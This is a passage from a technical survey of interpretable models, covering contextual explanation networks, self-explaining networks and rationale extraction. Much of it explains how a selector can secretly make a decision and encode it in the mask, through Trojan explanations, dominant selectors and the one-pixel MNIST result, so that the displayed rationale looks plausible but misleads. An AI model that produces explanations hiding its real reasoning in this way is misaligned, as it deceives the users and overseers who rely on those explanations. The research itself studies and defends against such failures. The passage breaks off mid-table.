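The readable step can take forms other than a single weighted sum. To predict how long patients in intensive care would survive, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used a conditional random field, a model that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of labels. It labels each time interval 0 if the patient is alive and 1 if dead. A 0 can never follow a 1, so two intervals allow only three sequences: 00, 01 and 11.

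Each interval t has its own weights θₜ, which give the patient a score sₜ for that interval. If we leave out some learned terms for the steps between intervals, the probability of a sequence is proportional to e raised to the sum of the scores in the intervals labelled 1. Suppose that s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1. The sums for 00, 01 and 11 are 0, 1 and 0, so the relative probabilities are 1, 2.72 and 1. The patient has a 21% chance of surviving both intervals (00), a 58% chance of dying in the second (01) and a 21% chance of dying in the first (11). A chart of the weights over time shows which attributes raise the risk early and which raise it later.

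The experiments used two public collections of patient records. SUPPORT2 has 9,105 records, and the researchers followed its patients for up to three years in weekly intervals. The PhysioNet collection has 4,000 records, each with 48 hours of measurements, and they followed its patients for 60 days. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether a patient would be alive at the times by which 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had died or left the study.

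| Model | SUPPORT2 (25 / 50 / 75%) | PhysioNet (25 / 50 / 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model, a standard statistical method | 84.1 / 73.7 / 47.6 | 93.0 / 69.6 / 49.1 |
| Random field with the same weights for all patients | 84.4 / 89.3 / 79.2 | 93.2 / 85.1 / 65.6 |
| Random field on features from a neural network | 87.7 / 89.6 / 80.1 | 93.9 / 86.3 / 68.1 |
| CEN | 84.4 / 96.2 / 83.3 | 94.8 / 87.5 / 70.1 |

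The CEN did better than the opaque neural version everywhere except at the earliest time in SUPPORT2. Reading its weights also helped Al-Shedivat and colleagues find a fault in the data. They noticed in a chart that one SUPPORT2 attribute recorded whether the patient had died in hospital, which gave away the outcome, so they removed it. Their published charts may show another leak. One of the most influential attributes is whether the patient was in a coma or on a breathing tube in month two, which nobody could know about a patient leaving hospital after ten days.

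The Uganda weights were easy to use because the context and attributes were separate, but in SUPPORT2 the same 50 variables served as both. Changing whether a patient has dementia would therefore change the weights as well as the attribute, so nobody can work out the effect from the displayed weights alone.

### Comparison with LIME

LIME fits a linear model to a network's outputs on samples around one case. Al-Shedivat and colleagues proved that when the network is a CEN with a deterministic encoder and a linear model, LIME recovers that model's weights with high probability, as long as the samples are close enough to the case.

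The proof starts from the CEN's score at a sampled point with attributes xₖ and context cₖ, which is the sum of xₖ weighted by φ(cₖ). If the encoder's output changes smoothly and cₖ is close to the original context, φ(cₖ) is almost equal to the original θ. All the scores that LIME records are therefore close to sums weighted by θ, so a linear model fitted to them must have nearly those weights.

This result shows that the two methods agree where there is a known right answer. It does not extend to other networks, which contain no θ for LIME to recover. The proof also assumes that LIME varies the attributes and the context independently. In a film review the same words supply both, so deleting "superb" removes an attribute and changes the weights of the remaining ones. LIME would measure the two effects together, while the CEN's list shows only the weights before the change.

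The methods differed more sharply in an experiment with noise. Al-Shedivat and colleagues added random noise to the attributes of the digits and film reviews but left the context intact. They then had LIME use the noisy attributes to explain an ordinary network that received only the clean context. They also trained CENs with the same clean context and noisy attributes. LIME's linear models reproduced the network's decisions almost perfectly at every noise level, even when the attributes were essentially noise, whereas the CENs' errors rose with the noise. The results were similar when they removed a random share of the attributes.

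LIME can match a model's outputs closely even when the attributes are meaningless, because it fits new weights for each case, and with hundreds of attributes some weights will usually match the outputs nearby. A user who saw only the close fit would have no warning of the problem. With a CEN, poor attributes measurably lower the accuracy. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* therefore argues that good accuracy is a reason to trust a CEN's weights, whereas a good fit is not a reason to trust LIME's. This argument holds only if the CEN relies on its attributes, because an encoder that determined the answer from the context alone would also be accurate. The CENs in these experiments evidently did rely on them, since errors rose when the attributes were poor even though the encoder still had the clean context.

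CENs also explain their predictions faster than LIME does. A trained CEN produced its weights for a digit in about 0.05 milliseconds, while LIME took 77 milliseconds. Training a CEN took up to 20% longer than training an ordinary network of the same design.

### When attributes set their own weights

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks, which drop the separate context. In the simplest version, Marcinkevičs and Vogt explain, the same variables serve as attributes and determine the weights:

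f(x) = θ(x) · x.

Without further conditions, this formula makes a network no easier to interpret. Suppose there is one attribute, x, with the weight θ(x) = 5 − x. At x = 3 the weight is 2 and the output is 2 × 3 = 6. Because the weight is positive, a reader might expect a larger x to give a larger output. But at x = 4 the weight is 1 and the output falls to 1 × 4 = 4. The displayed weight correctly describes how the network computed its output, but it misleads anyone who uses it to predict the effect of changing x.

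Self-explaining networks counter this with an addition to the loss that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖.

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how the output responds to a small change in each attribute. In the example, it is 5 − 2x = −1 at x = 3, while the weight is 2, so the penalty is 3λ. Training therefore favours networks whose displayed weights change slowly from case to case and roughly match the effect of a small change. The match is not exact because training balances it against accuracy, and it can fail for large changes.

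The design can also replace raw inputs with a small number of learned concepts, so an image needs a few weights instead of thousands. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted these concepts to preserve the relevant information, overlap little and be immediately understandable. Meeting the last condition still requires someone to check what each learned concept means. Quinn and colleagues later adapted the design to data on proportions, such as the mix of bacteria in a sample, and tested it on 25 microbiome datasets.

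### Contextualized models since 2023

The dictionary in a CEN keeps each atom short, but a mixture of atoms can be long. If one atom uses only brick walls and another only water, their mixture uses both, and a blend of all 16 could use most of the survey. *The Contextual Lasso* (2023) shortens the final list instead. The ordinary lasso is a regression that limits the total absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The contextual version applies the limit to the average over all contexts z:

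average of |β₁(z)| + … + |βₚ(z)| ≤ λ.

With λ = 2 and two equally common kinds of area, a city model could have a total of 3 and a rural model a total of 1. So the network can use a longer list where it needs one, and different attributes in different places.

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) applies the approach to medical decisions. Its context is the history of a case. A recurrent network processes this history step by step and produces the parameters of a model that predicts the decision from the observations. The model's weights can therefore change as the history grows. The paper expresses varying-coefficient models, CENs and its own method in the same form, as an encoding of the context multiplied by a matrix. They differ in the encoding, which is linear in a varying-coefficient model and computed by a deep network in a CEN.

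By 2026 the approach had spread through biomedicine. Yao and colleagues list uses in modeling individual patients' diseases, estimating how a treatment's effect differs between patients, and developing drugs. In some of these models, the encoder outputs a network of relationships, for instance between genes, instead of a list of weights. The pattern of missing measurements can also serve as context. Hospitals record different things about their patients, and a model can adjust its weights to the measurements available for each patient.

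Scientists in these fields often want to learn about the disease from the weights, which requires more than knowing that the model used them. Yao and colleagues point out that a single observation cannot determine its own parameters. If a household has both features and should score 1, its weights could be 2 and −1, or 0.5 and 0.5. Choosing between them requires a restriction, such as assuming that similar contexts have similar weights or using a small dictionary. Two CENs with different restrictions could therefore be equally accurate but give different weights, and each set of weights would correctly describe its own model.

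The designer also has some choice in how to divide variables into context and attributes. Yao and colleagues prove that, with squared error, linear predictions and fixed features, adapting parameters to a context is equivalent to a standard regression on combinations of input and context. In the simplest case, suppose the weight for brick walls is 1.5 times the share of built-up land in the image. Brick walls then add 1.5 × land × brick to the total. The survey answer about brick walls could equally set the weight for land, because the product would be the same. The designer therefore decides which variables the user sees as the explanation and which ones only adjust it.

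In the 2017 version of their paper, Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that the step from the context to the weights "is still uninterpretable". They suggest borrowing from Lei and colleagues and having the encoder select a rationale from the context. A user would then know which part of a text the weights came from, but nobody could interpret how the encoder turned that part into weights.

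## The case that seeing the selection does not show how it is used

Nobody can read how a CEN's encoder turns a satellite image into weights, and critics of rationale models say much the same about the selector. They accept that the predictor received only the rationale, but deny that this explains the answer. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) observe that rationales show which features contributed but not how the network combined them.

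Zheng and colleagues argue this case in detail in their critique, as do Jacovi and Goldberg in their paper on highlights. Both groups find the same fault in rationale models but propose opposite remedies.

### One word for positive, two for negative

Zheng and colleagues describe a model with three parts:

1. An ordinary opaque classifier reads the whole review and labels it.
2. A selector passes on the first word of the review if the label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
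3. A predictor learns to reproduce the label from those words alone.

An invented film review begins "The second act drags". The classifier outputs "positive", so the selector passes only "The" to the predictor, which outputs "positive" because it received one word. If the classifier had output "negative", the predictor would have received "The second". The model is as accurate as the opaque classifier because the number of words perfectly conveys the classifier's label. It also meets the narrow standard of faithfulness, because the predictor had no other input, but the word "The" does not explain why the review counts as positive.

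Any user would notice that something was wrong with this model, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. After the classifier labels the review, the selector passes on the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative words if it is negative. It finds them by measuring how close each word is to a prepared list of positive and negative words. If the film review was labelled positive, the selector might pass on "acting", "superb" and "moved". If the classifier had instead labelled the same review negative for a bad reason, such as the name of the studio, the selector would have passed on words like "drags" and "loud", and the predictor would still have given the same label as the classifier.

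The separate classifier isn't essential either, because a single network can learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together. The resulting model has exactly the structure of a normal rationale model. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn such behaviour without being designed to.

Their argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently flexible selector can work out the answer from the full text before it selects anything.
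2. It can then select words from which the predictor will produce that answer.
3. In that case, the reasons for the answer lie in the selector's computation, which nobody can read.
4. The resulting rationale can look just like one from a selector that merely gathered evidence.

If all four hold, a user who doesn't understand the selector cannot take the rationale as the explanation. The three positive words do support the predictor's answer, but the negative words would have supported the opposite answer equally well if the selector had passed those on instead. The selector's choice between the two sets determined the answer, and the user sees only the set it chose.

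Zheng and colleagues also compare a rationale with an embedding, the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Embeddings have some readable properties, since images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. But hardly anyone offers an embedding as the explanation of a classification, because the network that computed it is a black box. Zheng and colleagues see no reason to treat a rationale differently just because it consists of words. Their comparison leaves out the exclusion guarantee, though. A rationale shows which words the predictor did not have, while an embedding rules nothing out because it can mix information from every part of an image.

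### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a wider range of hidden signals. A Trojan explanation, in their terms, carries information in a way that its readers would not expect. They list three kinds for highlighted text:

- **The mask gives the label.** The selector might mark words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. The scheme with one or two words is also of this kind.
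- **Arbitrary tokens give the label.** The selector might pass on commas for one class and full stops for the other, or vary the number of capital letters.
- **One class is the default.** The selector might pass on praise from positive reviews and filler from negative ones. The predictor then outputs "negative" whenever it receives no praise.

All three are forms of encoding, and an omission can also be a signal. *Hide&Seek* (2026) uses this in a formal construction of a selector that behaves as intended, except that it omits one feature whenever that feature's value falls in a certain range.

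Whether a rationale is a Trojan depends partly on the reader. Someone who knew that filler meant "no praise found" could interpret a default-class rationale correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and conclude that it makes Trojans hard to prevent. A researcher can penalise a known code during training, but there is no limit to the codes a reader might fail to recognise.

### The dominant selector

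A rationale can also mislead when every selected word looks relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was "disappointed" by its length. They suppose that in the training data "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". They also suppose that the selector learned to imitate rationales marked by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The selector can then predict "negative" from "Iran" but pass on "disappointed" as the rationale. They call this a dominant selector.

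Some invented numbers show why the predictor would learn to use the information in the selector's choice. Suppose that 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 90% of those that also contain "Iran" are. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when "Iran" is present, 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives that word will be negative. The predictor therefore learns to treat "disappointed" as strong evidence, although it never receives "Iran". Of the 90% probability, 30 percentage points come from the selector's choice, since the word itself supports only 60%.

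The example needs some pressure against selecting "Iran". Without it, the selector could pass that word on, and the user would see the prejudice. Here the pressure comes from training on human rationales, which was meant to make the explanations more plausible but also made them less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem because users want to understand a decision and have not asked to be persuaded that it is right.

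They also imagine two models that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", while the other highlights several passages that together read like a summary. Suppose a user wants to check whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision. The first highlight doesn't help, because its selector evidently computed an answer and then selected a word that trivially supports it. The second looks more informative, but the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues is a reason for caution here too, since a selector can also pick a sensible-looking set of words after the decision.

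### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between what a model does and what people assume it is doing. They draw on social psychology, where an explanation of behaviour has two parts. Causal attribution identifies the events that led to an action. Social attribution adds an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People readily supply intentions even where there are none. In an experiment Heider and Simmel published in 1944, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes.

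A reader could reasonably take highlighted words as a summary or as evidence. The selector makes a summary before there is an answer, and the summary contains everything that informed the decision. It chooses evidence afterwards, to support a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-then-predict model guarantees neither. If the selector makes a hidden prediction, the process becomes "predict-select-predict". The rationale is then not a summary, because an answer guided the selection, and it is not evidence for a decision the predictor had already made, because the predictor decides only after receiving it.

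Jacovi and Goldberg go further and claim that these models cannot guarantee that the marked text is sufficient for the decision. This seems too strong. The predictor reached its answer from the marked text alone, so the text was sufficient for that predictor, even if a code in the mask made it so. The claim is correct if "sufficient" means that the words would support the answer through their ordinary meaning, which is probably how most users would understand the term.

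They propose a stricter standard than faithfulness, which they call aligned faithfulness. An explanation should describe the model's steps correctly, and the model should also behave as readers will assume it does. The standard therefore depends on the audience. Their account of how people interpret highlights comes from general research on human explanation, so it would need testing with the users of a particular model.

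### How far the defenders' replies reach

Defenders can reply that a possible failure may never occur. Zheng and colleagues built their selectors by hand, which doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Encoding a count in the selection doesn't help until the predictor has learned to use it, and the predictor can't learn this until the selections contain the count. Training might settle on meaningful words long before the two networks develop a code.

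But the usual training objective does not discourage a code. Lei and colleagues' penalties for beer reviews come to 0.0009 for selecting the first word of a text, 0.0012 for the first two words, and 0.0021 for the phrase "acting is superb". If the answers are equally accurate, the meaningless selections therefore score better. The high precision of Lei and colleagues' rationales is good evidence that their selector did not just mark the start of each review, but much weaker evidence against the disguised version, whose words would also come from relevant sentences.

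The reply therefore works against the claim that all rationale models hide their decisions. It doesn't defend the claim that rationales are explanations by construction, because that claim covers every model with this structure, and one counterexample refutes it. A defender who relies on what training usually produces needs measurements of trained models. Jacovi and Goldberg measured some and found that masks alone could predict the models' answers somewhat better than chance, but they acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the masks.

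Jain and colleagues' FRESH method partly solves this problem by training the selector and predictor separately, so the two networks cannot develop a code together. Its fixed rationale length also rules out the scheme with one or two words. But the scores that determine the rationale come from a network trained on the task with the full text. If those scores depend on that network's prediction, the rationales will too, and the new predictor can learn to exploit the pattern.

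Defenders can also point out that the exclusion guarantee holds in all these examples. In the review of the film about Iran, the predictor did not receive the word "Iran". Critics agree, but the guarantee covers only the final step. If someone complained that the model had marked the film down for its subject, it would be true to reply that the predictor never saw the word, even though the answer would have been different if the film had been about Hawaii.

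Recent descriptions still overstate the guarantee. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* describes the older two-part design as ensuring that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". In the scheme where the selector passes on one or two words, the classification depends only on the number of words, so replacing "The" with "A" would change nothing as long as the selector still passed on one word.

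### Predict first, then select and verify

To prevent hidden decisions, Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the decision openly before any selection. Their predict-select-verify design works as follows:

1. The predictor reads the full text x and gives an answer, y = predictor(x).
2. The selector chooses a mask m to support that answer.
3. The same predictor reads only the selected words. The rationale passes if predictor(m ⊙ x) = y.

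For the film review, the predictor first classifies the whole text as positive. The selector might then propose "superb", and the predictor has to return "positive" when given that word alone. The selector can't have caused the original answer, because it runs afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that Trojans and dominant selectors are impossible in this design. The rationale serves only as evidence for a decision already made, and it need not include everything the predictor used.

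The design also avoids any loss of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such a loss a failure of rationale models in its own right, since people can mark the reasons for a judgement without judging any worse. In the published results they collected, selecting first often increased the error, and roughly tripled it for the method of Bastings and colleagues on news topics. However, the networks compared were not always alike.

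The tradeoff is losing the exclusion guarantee. The predictor has read the whole review, including "drags", so the user can no longer rule out any part of it as an influence on the prediction. If a model gave a hospital's name as evidence for cancer, a doctor would learn that the name alone was enough for that prediction, but not whether the model had also relied on the scan.

Passing the check also doesn't make a rationale informative. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), a formal study, allows one classification to have several explanations, and in a long review many sets of words would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "nice" would probably still be a poor explanation for the book holder. They do not discuss a worse case, in which the predictor outputs "positive" for a blank text. Almost any neutral word would then pass as evidence for "positive", and the default-class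 problem would return at the verification step. Checking what the predictor does with a blank text, or with randomly chosen words, would reveal this.

Jacovi and Goldberg choose among the many possible rationales by using contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this class rather than that one?" The user names the alternative class and marks words that seem to support it. If the predictor does not output that class from the marked words, the user learns that it does not treat them as sufficient evidence. If the predictor does output that class, a search finds the smallest addition to the marked words that restores the original answer.

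One of their examples is a news item about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones. BERT classified it as science and technology, but the correct label was business. When given the article without its title, the model answered "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title changed the answer back to science and technology. An engineer who wants to fix the error can learn more from this than from a highlight of technology words, because it shows which words changed the answer.

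### Predictions from masked text

Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the predictor on sentences with missing words, though it was trained on complete ones. Networks can produce arbitrary outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so the predictor's output for "superb" surrounded by blanks may not reflect anything it learned about reviews. A rationale model avoids this problem because its predictor trains on masked text from the start.

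Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated the objection. They used BERT, which learns language by filling in masked words, and included randomly highlighted texts when they trained it on the classification task. BERT's original training alone would probably not have been enough. A rationale of three words in a twenty-word text masks 85% of the words, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that such networks are usually trained with only 12% or 15% masked, and may lose the ability to handle masks when they are trained on a new task.

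If removing certain words changes a trained network's answer, then the removal caused the change, even if the network never saw such inputs in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, and locate the problem in what people expect an explanation to tell them. If a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative and never sees a mask in training, its response to a mask must come largely from its random initialization and other training settings. An explanation that depends on this response would partly describe chance details of training, while the user expects it to describe what the network learned from the data.

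Hase and colleagues tested a remedy. For every training text, they added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This made the networks up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate when words were missing, but accuracy on full texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The remedy also showed that the older tests could mislead. On SNLI, where a model classifies the logical relation between two sentences, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that preserved the model's confidence. With only the selected words, ordinary networks' confidence in their original answer was on average 1.5 points higher than with the full text, while the confidence of networks trained on incomplete texts was 15.4 points lower. Sufficient rationales had been easy to find partly because the ordinary networks gave extreme answers to unfamiliar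 inputs. This difference was smaller on the other datasets.

Madsen and colleagues vary the share of masked words from 0% to 100% during training, and leave half of each batch intact to preserve accuracy on ordinary text. They then apply a statistical test to the network's internal values to check whether texts masked according to an explanation differ from the training data. The test can detect a difference but cannot prove that there is none. Even so, the objection of Zheng and colleagues now seems to set a condition that predict-select-verify must meet, and largely can if the predictor is trained for it.

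### Optimising a mask for an existing classifier

Often the classifier already exists and nobody wants to retrain it. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for a rationale with MaRC, a method they first presented at a conference in 2023. For each text, MaRC starts with a mask of values between 0 and 1 and improves it step by step, without using a selector network or changing the classifier.

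The mask blends each word's vector with that of a padding token, which normally fills unused space at the end of a text. With b for the padding, the method makes two versions of the text:

kept = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

removed = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ b.

It then looks for the mask that minimises

−log p(c | kept) + log p(c | removed) + α · (average of m)² + smoothness penalty,

where p(c | …) is the classifier's probability for the class c that the rationale should explain. The first term favours a rationale that is enough to produce the class. The second favours one that leaves no evidence for the class behind, and the third keeps it short. The smoothness penalty encourages whole phrases by letting each word's weight spread to its neighbours. The influence of word i on word j shrinks by the factor exp(−d² / σᵢ), where d is their distance and the method also adjusts σᵢ. With σᵢ at 4, the next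 word receives 78% of the weight, and a word three places away receives 11%.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a standard BERT classifier. Its rationales matched human-marked words better than those of the other post-hoc methods did, with an F1 score of 0.473 against 0.436 for LIME. Keeping only the highest-scoring words, in steps from 5% to 95% of the text, lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.028 on average, while deleting those words lowered it by 0.518. Only Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the output changes, did better on both measures. Without the second term in MaRC's objective, deletion lowered the probability by only 0.304.

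MaRC cannot develop a code between two networks, because it trains neither a selector nor a predictor. But the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies more strongly to it than to predict-select-verify, because the classifier trained only on ordinary reviews, and no text contains a blend of a word and a padding token. Brinner and Zarrieß warn that optimising an input can quickly lead to unpredictable behaviour. Image networks, for example, have confidently recognised objects in what looked like random noise. MaRC reduces this risk with a smoothness penalty and by adding random noise during the search. It also uses padding because the classifier has already learned to ignore it. These measures do not establish that the classifier treats the blended texts as it would real ones. The search is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text with BERT.

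The result also depends on how the method scores the class. For a photograph of an animal, MaRC highlighted only the head and tail when it used the usual probability, because those parts distinguished the animal from other classes. It highlighted every part that indicated the right class when the score put less weight on ruling out the others. The mask changed even though the classifier and its answer stayed the same, much as a contrastive explanation depends on the alternative.

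Zhou and Shah, two of the four critics who wrote the 2021 paper, later took a similar approach in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). They search directly for the words that score best when kept and when deleted. According to Madsen and colleagues, the paper treats the problem of unfamiliar inputs as separate and does not solve it.

### Evidence for one side

Zheng and colleagues also want selection to come first because they think a selector should be an "unbiased evidence collector", which highlights everything relevant and leaves the predictor to weigh the evidence for each class. A rationale chosen to support a decision already made would leave out the evidence against it. In the film review, a rationale for "positive" would never include "drags" or "loud".

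Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that when a method chooses features for the predicted class, that class can be more probable given the chosen features than given all of them. In their example, a clinician has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model estimates the patient's risk of dying at 52%. If the highlights contain only what raises the risk, the clinician misses the findings that lower it, some of which might have affected the treatment.

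The search results of Hase and colleagues show a large effect of this kind. On reports of medical trials, their best search method found words that made the model about 20 points more confident in its answer than the full text did. The gap was almost the same in networks trained on incomplete texts, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the main cause. MaRC's objective also rewards selections that make the classifier more confident than the full text does. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for a whole review and 0.98 for the words of praise alone, removing the criticism improves the objective's first term from 0.36 to 0.02.

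Jethani and colleagues recommend choosing features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their values for the full input. If predict-select-verify used this rule, the highlighted notes for the patient with a 52% risk would have to give a risk near 52%, whereas the original version requires only the same class. To pass, the highlights would usually have to include some reassuring findings.

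Selecting first does not guarantee balance either, since the disguised selector also shows only one side. Zheng and colleagues therefore insist that people must be able to understand the selector, but they do not build one that meets this condition. In their small user study, participants did about as well as guessing at recognising a selector's real choices. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a true summariser should have no access to the task on which the predictor trains. In 2020 they knew of no model with that property, and it would be hard to achieve, because the selector would have to choose words without access to the question that determines which ones matter.

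## Can the selector or the context encoder decide the answer alone?

Several proofs show that joint training of a select-then-predict model often gives the best score to a selector that makes the decision itself and signals it to the predictor. These proofs are relevant to the defenders' reply that ordinary training might never produce a deceptive selector like those Zheng and colleagues built by hand. A context encoder can make the decision in much the same way and signal it through the weights it generates, although the known results about CENs are weaker.

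### How much a mask can carry

A mask that selects one of n features can carry log₂ n bits, because there are n possible masks. An image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice of a single pixel can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

A selector can encode far more information in its choice of words when the rationale is longer. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 words out of 100, so the choice can carry just under 44 bits. A selector could use it to encode the answers to 43 yes-or-no questions about a review, when the predictor needs the answer to only one. Shortening the rationale doesn't solve the problem, because a choice between two words is enough to encode a positive-or-negative label.

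These numbers establish only that a code would fit into the mask. Whether training favours such a code depends on what it rewards.

### Why joint training rewards a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* writes the goal of joint training as maximising

average of [log p(y | m ⊙ x) − λ · R(m)],

where p(y | m ⊙ x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer y, and R(m) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. This is essentially the trade-off that Lei and colleagues used for beer reviews, with a logarithm in place of the squared error and no penalty for scattered words.

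Lemma 1 of the paper concerns tasks where the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features. At the optimum of joint training, the selector then passes on at most one feature per input. For the digits, the proof idea runs as follows:

1. Assign one pixel position to each digit. The selector reads the whole image, works out the digit and passes on the pixel in the assigned position.
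2. The predictor learns the assignments, so it gives the right digit a probability of 1. Since log 1 = 0 and no logarithm of a probability is higher, the first term of the objective is as good as it can be.
3. Passing on more pixels can't improve the first term, but it raises the penalty. Any selector that sometimes passes on two or more pixels therefore has a lower score than one that uses this code.

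The brightness of the chosen pixel doesn't matter here. The lemma allows an optimum where the selector doesn't encode the label in special cases, such as when one feature determines the label. But no single pixel determines which digit a person wrote, so for MNIST the optimal selector must encode the digit in its choice of pixel.

Real labels are usually noisy, and Lemma 3 extends the argument to them. The mask can work like a row number in a table of probabilities that the predictor has memorised. With at most one of 784 pixels selected, there are 785 possible masks, including the empty one. For a yes-or-no label, these could encode the probability in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. Even in a twenty-word review, the 21 masks with at most one word would allow steps of 5 points. Unlike Lemma 1, Lemma 3 shows only that a suitable selector and predictor exist, not that they are the best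 pair.

Both lemmas assume networks flexible enough to work out the answer and agree on a code. Lemma 1 also describes the optimum, so it doesn't predict where training will stop. It still counters part of the defender's reply, because training wouldn't normally weed out a selector that encodes its decision, and a better optimiser would make the problem worse.

### Ninety-six per cent from one pixel

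The same paper tested whether this happens in real training. One of the methods it tested was L2X, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018 to find the most informative features of each input. L2X trains a selector and a predictor jointly, and fixes the number of selected features in advance instead of penalising it. The test used 60,000 MNIST images for training and 10,000 others for evaluation. When the selector gave the predictor a single pixel, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels.

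If a pixel is either black or white, one pixel in a fixed position supports at most two guesses, so accuracy on ten equally common digits can't exceed 20%. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes the selected pixels as black background, so their values were no help. A separate predictor that had not trained with the selector got 11.4% right from the same pixels, which is close to guessing.

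The researchers arrived at one pixel by trying limits between 1 and 200 pixels and keeping the smallest one that stayed within five percentage points of the full network's accuracy. With a jointly trained selector, this method picked the limit at which the rationale was least useful as an explanation, even though the method seems a sensible way to find the most concise one.

Two other jointly trained methods did this to a lesser degree. The researchers built one for comparison, and it passed on few or no pixels for images of 1 and 7, so the missing pixels themselves became a signal. The other, INVASE (2019), selected much the same pixels for every digit, which the researchers attributed to poor optimisation. Both still classified about 93% of images correctly.

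A limit of one pixel is also an extreme setting, because the model can be accurate only if the selector encodes the answer in its choice of pixel. A selector that may pass on a tenth of a film review can usually find words that express the reviewer's opinion, so the model can be accurate without such a code. The result shows that ordinary joint training can produce a selector that makes the whole decision, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens with text.

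### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

A selector can hide part of the decision even when the selected values do matter. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for a patient who arrives with chest pain. Doctors measure troponin in the blood as a sign of heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan is probably the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may be unrelated to the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is a branching feature (the paper calls it a control flow feature) because its value determines which other features are relevant.

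In an example from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, a jointly trained selector uses the result of a troponin blood test to choose which image to give the predictor: a heart scan if the result is abnormal, or an X-ray if it is normal. The selector leaves out the troponin result itself, which the predictor can infer from the type of image. A doctor who sees a heart scan in the rationale could reasonably conclude that the blood test had no influence.

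Lemma 2 extends this to labels that follow a decision tree, in which branching features lead to different groups of relevant features. The proof compares a selector that passes on the branching features and the relevant group with one that passes on only the group. Because each branch has its own group, the mask identifies the branch, and the predictor does equally well with either selector. The second selector scores higher because it selects fewer features.

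The lemma applies only when the two branches have different groups of relevant features. If the same features were relevant in both branches but had opposite effects, selecting them would not reveal the branch. The proof also compares only two selectors, and by Lemma 3 a pure code that ignores all the feature values might select fewer features than either of them.

The researchers tested the prediction on artificial data with eleven random variables, where the sign of the eleventh decided which formula produced the label. In one dataset, the label depended on the first two variables if the eleventh was negative and on the next four otherwise. A complete rationale would therefore need three or five variables, but a predictor that can see which variables were selected needs only two or four. According to the lemma, joint training should never select the eleventh variable. INVASE selected it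 in 38% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset, and L2X in 24% to 62%. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a selection limit loose enough to allow an extra variable. Training therefore moved much of the way towards the lemma's optimum but did not reach it.

### A definition of encoding

In the digits example, the selected value is irrelevant, while in the troponin example, the heart scan is real evidence. Puli and colleagues cover both cases with one definition, based on the two pieces of information a rationale contains, which are the values of the selected features and the fact that the selector chose them.

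Let v be a set of features, x_v their values in a given input, and E_v a variable that equals 1 if the selector chose exactly this set and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some selections that have a positive probability of occurring,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

The right-hand side covers all inputs in which these features have the values a, whichever features the selector chose, while the left-hand side covers only those for which it chose exactly these features. If the label's probability differs between the two groups, the selector's choice carries information about the label that the values alone don't.

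The invented reviews of the film about Iran fit the definition because the probability of a negative review is 0.9 when the selector selects "disappointed", but only 0.6 among all reviews that contain the word.

For a case where the values are pure noise, suppose that a clinic has to tell pneumonia from a cold and records three facts about each patient: whether the patient is tall, whether the patient has dark hair, and whether a laboratory test is positive. All eight combinations are equally common, and the test is always right. A selector reads all three facts, passes on the height if the patient has pneumonia, and otherwise passes on the hair colour. (Puli and colleagues use height and hair colour in the same way, and the numbers here are invented.)

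| Tall | Dark hair | Test | Diagnosis | Predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | negative | cold | hair: not dark |
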